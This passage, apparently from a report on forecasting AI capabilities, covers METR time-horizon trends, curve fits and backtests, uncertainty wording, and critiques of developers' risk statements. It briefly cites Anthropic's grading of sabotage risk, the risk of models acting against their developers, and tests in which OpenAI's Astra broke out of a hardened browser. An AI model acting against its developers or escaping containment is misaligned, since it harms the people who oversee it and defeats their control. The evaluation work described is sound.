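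According to METR's limitations post, the parameter d alone can move the AI Futures model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to set it. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar effect on the model's date for superintelligence. Raising d from the default 0.92 to 1 moved that date from July 2034 to after 2045. METR's post accepts that there is a good argument for a value below 1. A machine that could do everything people can do would have no limit on its time horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. But the argument doesn't show whether the acceleration begins at a time horizon of eight hours or eight years.

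The blog post on METR's trajectories tried several shapes on the same data. All fitted about equally well, but they gave these average dates for a 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
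| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The quadratic curve always accelerates. The power law can accelerate or slow down, and it accelerates on this data. A fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reached either length. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were right, so any single row gives far too narrow a range. The post warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the human times as exact. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that older models would favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. Adding them still left the ranking of the curves unclear.

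#### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models on METR's original suite. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before the newest models in the data came out. The curve's squared error was much lower than that of METR's exponential.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues measured error in the horizons themselves, so misses on the latest models make up nearly all of the error. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

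The curve also implies a ceiling of three to four hours, because a symmetric S-curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, when the best horizons were between one and a half and two hours. METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. That estimate alone was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling, but METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 soon made the ceiling very hard to defend.

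Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible, though they later turned the work into a conference position paper with a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They are right about the fragility. A curve can fit past data better than its rival and still be badly wrong within months, and this applies equally to the exponential.

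### Choosing which models to include

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. The end of 2026 is 402 days later, so the projected horizon is

320 minutes × 2^(402/doubling time in days)

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Range from the starting estimate |
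|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | 12 to 50 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | 24 to 102 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | 65 to 278 hours |

The last column replaces 320 minutes with the two ends of its 95% interval, 170 and 729 minutes. The longest projection is about five and a half times the shortest, and the uncertainty about one model's horizon adds a factor of about four on top. (METR's later finding of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra is closest to the middle row, but it comes from a different suite.)

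METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Extrapolated to the end of 2026, that interval gives a range of 30 to 72 hours, which excludes the projections from both of the other windows. The interval covers uncertainty about the trend within its window, but not about whether the window should start in 2023.

A longer window includes more models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, but it also mixes different periods. The fit since 2019 depends on three early GPT models that METR didn't run on its new suite, so it had to reuse their estimates from the original one. A short window follows the latest pace but relies on few models and the noisiest measurements. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, the 122 hours in the table would be 69.

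Forecasters should choose the date range for a trend for a reason that doesn't depend on the result. For example, they could start in late 2024 because the arrival of reasoning models changed how developers improve their models. A forecaster who tries five starting dates and publishes the most dramatic trend has no better evidence than one who tries a single date, and readers can't tell the difference unless the report lists all five.

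### Testing the method on past data

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what was known before each date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods this way. Each uses either the release date or the training compute of the best models so far as its input. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from that input with an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-curve.

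They used two such measures. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The idea behind the extra step is that a general measure may follow a simpler trend than any one benchmark, and that data on many models can help fit the second curve.

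The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally used the first three to predict the fourth. This is an expanding-window backtest, because the training data grows at each step. They counted only predictions for models that were the best of their time. The typical errors, as root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

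| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from the date, then the score from PC-1, and was typically off by about 8 percentage points. Using Elo instead of PC-1 was second best, at 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model has a rating, while PC-1 requires a full set of benchmark scores and stops working when those benchmarks saturate. But an Elo rating depends on the pool of models it was calculated from, so a forecast of next year's Elo describes strength relative to today's models.

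The forecasts that followed probably have larger errors than the 8 and 9.5 points measured in the backtest. Some test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues admit they have little evidence about longer ones. Few leading models were available to test on. Choosing the best of six methods also favours one that was partly lucky, just as record scores tend to be too high. The backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks, while the forecasts were for tests in which a model works as an agent with tools.

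#### The forecasts for January 2026

The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (METR's AI research tasks). Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on the first two, using a simple harness that gave each model two command shells and a file editor and set a cap of 50 messages and two million tokens. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models.

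The paper makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast uses only results from the paper's own simple harness and estimates what a model will score without special effort. The high forecast adds the best public results, whose harnesses may allow several attempts or include instructions written for the benchmark. The difference was already large, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

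| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%.) The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly above 80.9%, the best published score in February 2026. The gap on Cybench was smaller, probably because people had put little effort into eliciting good performance on it. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the expert baseline, and there were no public results with strong elicitation.

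A low and a high forecast estimate different quantities, each with its own uncertainty, so they aren't the two ends of an interval. The high forecast is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, which makes it more relevant to most safety decisions. But its data points come from different harnesses, so its trend mixes better models with better elicitation, and a forecaster can't tell how much of the rise will continue if either slows down.

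Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach a fixed score. With high elicitation, they expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With low elicitation, they expected it in January 2028. For RE-Bench, they expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Each interval extends further after the expected date than before it, partly because a small decrease in the trend's slope delays that date by more than an equal increase brings it forward.

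The paper's main caveat concerns inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Nearly all its data came from models that had improved mainly through larger pretraining. The method does not account for reasoning models, which OpenAI's o1 had just introduced, so the paper warns that even its high forecast might be too cautious. A backtest can't reveal this problem because it includes only changes that have already happened.

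### How wide the range should be

A trend forecast can be wrong for three reasons. The fitted slope may be wrong because the data are few and noisy, the next model may fall above or below the line as earlier ones did, or the trend may change. The line's confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the fit, while a prediction interval also covers the scatter of individual models around the line. Neither includes the chance that the trend will change unless the forecaster models it.

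For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a prediction at date x is

s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, x̄ is the average release date and xᵢ are the individual dates. Removing the first 1 gives the standard error of the line itself. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data, because a small error in the slope matters more the further the line runs.

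Suppose that eleven models came out at equal intervals over three years and scatter around the trend by half a doubling. The 95% ranges then extend this far in each direction:

| Forecast for | Confidence interval of the line | Prediction interval for one model |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the last model | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.5 |
| One year later | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.8 |
| Three years later | factor of 3.1 | factor of 4.0 |

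In a near-term forecast, most of the uncertainty about a new model comes from the scatter of individual models around the trend, but further into the future, uncertainty about the trend's slope becomes the larger source. A chart that shades only the trend's confidence interval leaves out the scatter, so it would mislead readers most about the next model to be released.

Suppose the trend is three doublings a year, and the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the pace is about to double and a 10% chance that it is about to halve. One year out, these possibilities widen the 95% range from a factor of 2.8 on each side of the central forecast to a factor of about 4 below it and 11 above it. Most of this range comes from the two 10% probabilities, which no regression can supply. The forecaster has to justify them with evidence, such as how often past trends have broken, and should publish them so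 that others can substitute their own.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that gives prediction intervals directly. It covers 285 language models from 170 families and twelve benchmarks. Each family has hidden strengths in four skills, and ability in each skill also rises with the number of parameters and training tokens. To predict an untested model's score, the method repeatedly draws plausible values for the model's constants, then for the family's strengths, and then for the score itself. The interval is the middle 95% of the simulated scores, so it includes both estimation error and scatter.

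Cai and colleagues tested the fitted trend on models they had left out of the fit, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They report that "nearly all" the 95% intervals contained the real score. An exact percentage would have been more useful, because "nearly all" could mean 99%, which would make the intervals too wide, or 90%, which would make them too narrow. Most of the width came from scatter around the trend rather than estimation error, so more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the intervals much. The intervals were especially wide for GPQA and MuSR because scores on those two benchmarks don't rise cleanly with model size.

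The test was also easier than forecasting future models. The data included smaller models from the same families as the left-out models, often trained in the same way and at about the same time. Good coverage on the left-out models supports predicting a larger version of a known model, but it gives no evidence about a model from a new family two years from now, when the relation between size and skill may have changed.

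### Whether to extrapolate at all

Some trends in computing have lasted far longer than sceptics expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and scaling laws that have held while compute grew by several orders of magnitude. It adds that independent trends, such as those in compute and time horizons, can confirm or contradict one another.

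The tasks behind METR's trend range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual horizons hardly change the long-run slope. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it can't have built the exponential pattern into the results.

Agreement between trends is weaker evidence when the trends share data, as it is between correlated benchmarks. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, and the full set is about as diverse as if it came equally from two sources.

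A more basic objection to extending a fitted exponential is that it may consist of several S-curves. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress came from larger pretraining until those gains began to level off, and then from reasoning. They prove that if abilities multiply together and each follows its own S-curve, overall growth can stay steep until the last S-curve levels off, and then it stops. The earlier data would not show that this S-curve was the last. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods about as often as they have so far.

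Fitted trends have repeatedly continued as researchers assumed they would, which is a reason to keep extrapolating them, but only over short periods. A forecast for the next six months depends mostly on methods that developers already have, while a forecast for 2031 depends on methods that nobody has invented. Evaluators also can't tell from the data which of several curves is right, and at that distance the curves' forecasts differ by years. Evaluators can reasonably publish a single trend with a prediction interval for about as far ahead as their backtests reached. For later dates, they would do better to publish the results of several curves, with a probability for each.

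A developer that doesn't extrapolate and plans its safeguards around the current model is still forecasting that the next model will be no more capable. Past results support that forecast less than they support any of the fitted curves.

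## Putting uncertainty into words and charts

A forecaster who has put a probability on each curve must then communicate it to readers. Many reports use words such as "likely" or "low risk", which readers interpret differently, or a chart that hides most of the uncertainty.

### Probability and confidence

A probability expresses how likely something is. Confidence here means a judgement of how good the evidence behind that probability is. Suppose two evaluators each see a 30% chance that a model will pass the hypothetical developer's 90% cutoff by the end of 2027. The first relies on a trend through twenty models and a backtest, and the second on two scores and intuition. One new result should barely change the first evaluator's estimate but could easily double the second's.

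The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to express confidence and likelihood on separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far the evidence and the experts agree. These levels aren't probabilities and are unrelated to the 95% in a confidence interval.

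American intelligence analysts follow a directive called ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) To avoid confusion, it forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The two scales use similar words for different probabilities:

| Term (IPCC / ICD 203) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
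| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the scale intelligence analysts use and "about as likely as not" on the scale the IPCC uses for climate science. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". If a report uses these words without naming a scale, readers have to guess what probabilities they mean.

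Neither the IPCC scale nor the ICD 203 scale is much use for describing the risk of a catastrophe. A 1-in-200 chance of disaster calls for very different precautions from a 1-in-100,000 chance, but the IPCC has one term for both, and the ICD 203 bands don't go below 1%.

### How readers misread the words

Intelligence agencies adopted fixed probability bands after a long history of misunderstandings. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey in which people largely agreed on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant but disagreed widely about other expressions. It also noted that "may", "could" and "we believe" convey a probability less directly.

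Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one expressed. The answers were too close to 50%, so readers took "very likely" to be less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" to be more likely. The answers also depended partly on readers' views about climate change. When the numerical range appeared beside the word, readers came closer to the intended meaning, whatever their views. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries in a 2014 follow-up.

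These results come mostly from lay readers of climate statements, so they don't show how well an official would understand a system card. But adding the range, as in "very likely (80–95%)", takes up hardly any more space, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Giving probabilities as numbers doesn't remove every problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. They also cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. This is a particular problem for safety reports, where the consequences are often catastrophic.

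### What would show the statement to be wrong?

ICD 203 says analysts should be clear enough that others can later check their accuracy, and should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Several prominent statements about AI do not meet these standards.

#### Progress to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes plausible paths to 2030 as ranging from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", with "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. It sets out four scenarios, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible, so almost any outcome by 2030 would be consistent with the report.

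A forecast that ranges from stagnation to explosive growth and reports "little expert consensus" can still be a reasonable summary of the evidence. The IPCC guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know, and to describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. "Little expert consensus" describes the level of agreement, but not the evidence. The same guidance also warns against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and a range this wide comes close to that.

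The report also claims, more specifically, that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will be able to complete well-scoped software tasks of several days by 2030. It gives the current rate as one doubling every seven months, starting from tasks of about 30 minutes at 80% success. After seven doublings, or 49 months, the task length would reach 64 hours, or eight working days. The conclusion therefore follows from the condition by arithmetic. Whether the rate will hold is uncertain, and the report gives no probability for that. With a doubling time of four months, the task length would reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in the same 49 months.

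Elsewhere, the report quotes forecasts as probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of AI progress into two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. Both figures fall within "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so using only that word would have hidden that one median was 2.5 times the other.

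#### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's wording on Astra's cyber abilities changed twice in under four weeks. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

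"Cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence rather than Astra itself. It would be true whether OpenAI put the chance at 2% or 90%, and nothing Astra did later could have proved it false. The statement was still useful, because OpenAI strengthened its controls and paused work that didn't meet them. But "we think it more likely than not" would have been much more informative to a defender deciding how urgently to prepare.

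The September statement is easier to check. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

- develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems"
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal

OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recent ones. The software's maintainers can confirm those two flaws, and outside testers with the same access can try to repeat the other results.

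Some of the wording is imprecise. "Many" has no numerical threshold, so two people could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether Astra qualifies. The policy's first condition requires the model to work "without human intervention", while the September post has "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed one hint from an expert would meet the post's version but not the policy's. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts helped. The claim is also much easier to confirm than to refute, as capability claims usually are.

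Press coverage can loosen a threshold further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that the August assessment was preliminary and that Astra had not yet received the Critical label. But its paraphrase of the threshold left out "many" and "all severity levels" and allowed "little or no human guidance", so far more models would meet it.

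#### Very low and low risk

Anthropic grades the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 called this risk "very low but not negligible". In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model with Fable 5, an earlier model it had rated as posing "very low alignment risk". *Claude Opus 5*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the fuller rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low rather than very low".

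None of these grades gives a probability or a period. Both "low" and "very low" will look right if no catastrophe follows, and if one does, Anthropic could say that unlikely things sometimes happen. The grades are hard to tell apart even inside the company. The summary in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. A reader who had seen only the summary could not have noticed the mistake.

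The comparisons are more informative than the grades. They show that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, and that the risk can increase at least once and still be graded "very low".

Anthropic explains the move to "low" by citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. More uncertainty can raise a small probability, so the change may well be justified, even though the explanation seems to mix probability with confidence. Suppose an evaluator was sure that the risk was 1 in 1,000 and now sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 20. The overall risk becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, six times the old figure. Anthropic's explanation would be clearer if it gave a rough order of magnitude for the risk and, in a separate sentence, the company's confidence in the evidence.

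#### At least 16 hours

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning about measurements above 16 hours. So 16 hours is the limit of what METR could measure reliably, and the model's true horizon could be far longer.

An estimate of "at least 16 hours" could turn out to be wrong. If METR ran the same version on a suite with many more long tasks, it might get 10 hours, which wouldn't be very surprising given how wide the intervals are at such lengths. But "at least" sounds like a guarantee, and a careful reader could mistake 16 hours for the lower end of a 95% interval. A report could avoid this by saying "Our best estimate is above 16 hours, but we can't tell from our tasks how far above" and giving the interval's lower end beside it.

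### A biology trial that found no significant difference

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The primary endpoint was completing a whole series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The difference was not statistically significant.

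Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio between the success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 2.8. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it, so it doesn't establish that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory.

The trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would have needed more than 600 people.

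Individual tasks give more information because many more people finished one task than finished them all. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one, because researchers can be drawn to whichever analysis shows an effect. Reporting that AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful would be as wrong as reporting that it has no effect.

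To claim that an effect is too small to matter, evaluators need to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and show that the whole interval lies below that size. If a doubling is the smallest worrying effect, both intervals here extend past it. A fair sentence for a system card would be: "In a trial of 153 novices with mid-2025 models, AI made no significant difference to completing the full series, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling." The sentence dates the models because the result may not apply to later ones.

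### Charts

ICD 203 applies the same analytic standards to charts as to text. This is a good rule for AI evaluations, because many people will see the chart without the report.

On a linear axis that ends at Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, GPT-4's 4 minutes would be about half a percent of the way up, and nearly all progress would seem to have happened in the last year. A logarithmic axis is better for judging whether a trend has changed, because it gives every doubling the same height and so shows steady exponential growth as a straight line.

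A log axis makes uncertainty look smaller. Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours takes up a fifth of the height on a log axis from one second to 100 hours, but three-fifths on a linear axis from zero to 100 hours. Printing "5 h" and "66 h" at the ends of the bar helps readers who don't think in logarithms.

A chart without intervals can also mislead readers about thresholds. Suppose a model scores 86% and the cutoff is 90%. The chance that its true score is above the cutoff is roughly 2% if the standard error is 2 points and roughly 21% if it is 5 points, but the chart looks the same in both cases. Where a chart has to leave the intervals out, evaluators should note this in the caption, as METR does for the success curves of individual models.

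A trend line should change from solid to dashed at the last measured model, with a prediction interval from there on. The line can also extend past the data by rising to time horizons longer than the tasks can measure. METR prints its warning about measurements beyond 16 hours on the chart itself, where someone who copies the image is more likely to keep it. A value known only as a lower bound should appear as an upward arrow, because a dot looks like a measurement.

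METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon. A gap on the chart may therefore reflect METR's workload rather than slower progress.

Record-breaking results usually get a label with one number, such as "12 hours", and people repeat that number. A label can include the success rate and the range and still be short, as in "12 h at 50% success (5–66)".

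### Two sentences rewritten

Suppose the hypothetical developer, having measured its 62% score in October 2026, writes: "Our models will reach the hacking threshold in fourteen months." This is overconfident, because it gives one date from one curve through two points, and the S-shaped curve crosses the cutoff seven months later. A better version would keep the developer's precise target and add probabilities, which are invented here:

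> We estimate a 40% chance that by 31 December 2027 one of our released models will break into at least 90 of the 100 servers in version 2 of our task set, with one attempt and two million tokens per server. Our 80% range for the date is June 2027 to December 2029. We assume that our training budget will keep growing as it did last year. We have low confidence in these figures because we based them on only two models. If our next model, due in April 2027, scores under 65%, we will move the dates later.

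The statement of low confidence is in its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires. The last sentence also follows the directive by identifying what would change the analysts' judgement.

An empty sentence has the opposite fault. "Open-weight models may pose significant cyber risks in future" is safe from contradiction, but gives a hospital's security team nothing to plan with. A version that could turn out to be wrong might read:

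> If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, we estimate an 85% chance (range 70% to 95%) that by 30 June 2027 an open-weight model will take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, at least once in ten attempts under the conditions AISI used in May 2026.

Mythos Preview managed this in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026. Seven months later is December, so the deadline leaves some room for delay. Requiring only one success makes the result depend less on luck. If the forecast had required five successes, a model with a true success rate of 60% would still have fallen short about one time in six.

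The forecast applies only if open-weight models don't fall further behind, so it can't be proved wrong if they do. The forecaster should also publish a probability that doesn't depend on this condition.

### Whether numbers suggest false precision

Rounding a probability to the nearest five or ten points addresses much of the objection to stating it as a number. Many experts are reluctant to write "85%" because nobody can tell it from 80% or 90%, and because a number looks as if it came from a calculation. Their objection is fair for a figure like "83.7%".

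Wilson and colleagues describe interval probabilities, in which an evaluator who can't justify a single figure such as 40% might put the chance between 25% and 50%. This range means the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and no more likely than getting heads in one flip. They also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful evaluator's knowledge may be weak, because there may be very little data.

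A forecast worded without numbers is still imprecise. A security chief who should act on any danger above 10% has to turn "may" into a number anyway, and will probably do it less well than the expert who wrote the word. Numbers also let others score a forecaster's record over many predictions, which they can't do if the forecasts only say "may".

The objection is strongest when experts have almost nothing to base a number on. The IPCC guidance matches the precision of a statement to the evidence. If experts don't know whether something will rise or fall, they should describe what it depends on and give no number. If they know the direction but not the size, they should give only the direction and their confidence in it. An order of magnitude, a range, a probability and a full distribution require progressively better evidence.

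Within one report, evaluators should give a success rate on 100 servers as a percentage with an interval, and a forecast of when a model will reach a given score as a wide date range with a probability. An order of magnitude may be the most precise estimate anyone can defend for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. If a developer published "0.03%", it would invite more trust than its evidence could support.

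## Checking past forecasts against outcomes

Once the outcome is known, anyone can score a numerical forecast using simple, well-established rules. But few forecasts about AI have resolved, and many of those turned out right or wrong for the same reason.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

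Forecasters get the best Brier score on average, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks a model has a 70% chance of passing a threshold, and says so, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Confident misses are expensive, as five invented forecasts show:

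| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 60% | no | 0.36 |
| 20% | no | 0.04 |
| 10% | yes | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the score from forecasting 50% every time, although three of the five forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. If the last forecast had been 30% instead of 10%, the average would have been 0.20.

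A Brier score means little without a baseline, because some questions are much easier than others. Suppose forecasters predict whether each of ten new models will cross a capability threshold, and two models do. Someone who knew only that about a fifth of such models cross, and said 20% each time, would score 0.16. A forecaster who scored 0.12 on the same questions improved on that baseline by 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 25%. A forecaster who scored 0.16 did no better than the baseline, though still better than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time.

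Other forecasters can also serve as the baseline. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared AI models with users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best models of the time did worse than the users with the strongest tournament records, but might have matched the average user.

When the forecast is a range, the simplest check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should do so. But a forecaster can get high coverage just by being vague, since "between one minute and a century" will contain almost any time horizon. The interval score corrects for this by charging for width:

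interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of the miss

α is the share of outcomes that the interval should miss. For an 80% interval it is 0.2, so each point outside the interval costs ten. Suppose one forecaster predicts a benchmark score of 60% to 80% and another predicts 30% to 95%. If the result is 75%, they score 20 and 65, and the narrow forecast wins easily. If the result is 85%, the narrow forecast scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 and narrowly loses.

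### How little a short record proves

Suppose a forecaster has made 20 independent forecasts with 80% intervals. If each interval really has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, the chance that 12 or fewer do is about 3%, so a count of 12 would be fair evidence of overconfidence. But this test often misses overconfidence. If each interval has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, there is still a 42% chance that 13 or more do.

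The chance that every forecast misses depends heavily on whether the forecasts are independent. Five well-calibrated, independent 80% intervals would all miss 0.03% of the time. If the five always hit or miss together, they are effectively one forecast, and the chance is 20%.

Errors in AI forecasts are partly correlated. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and coding at about the same time, so forecasters who hadn't expected them were probably too low on all three. The design effect used earlier for grouped tasks gives a rough estimate of how much information this correlation removes. If the correlation between errors is 0.3, 20 forecasts carry about as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or three, independent forecasts.

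### The benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that the forecasters had to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions up to postgraduate level. The other two concern recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model, and recognising actions in videos. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*:

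| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MATH forecast was 38 points too low. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, so a forecast of no progress would have been 43 points too low, which is only slightly worse. The Hypermind forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

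Part of the overconfidence came from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution could be, according to one forecaster's comment on the post. The forecaster saw a 40% chance that, without the limit, their 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had underestimated progress too, and in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. These forecasts were much better than the first year's, though he was forecasting only one year ahead and had just seen how fast scores could rise. Two results are also too few to show that he is well calibrated.

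The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, held a tournament in 2022 for superforecasters and subject experts. In 2025 it scored some of their AI forecasts by looking up how much probability each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
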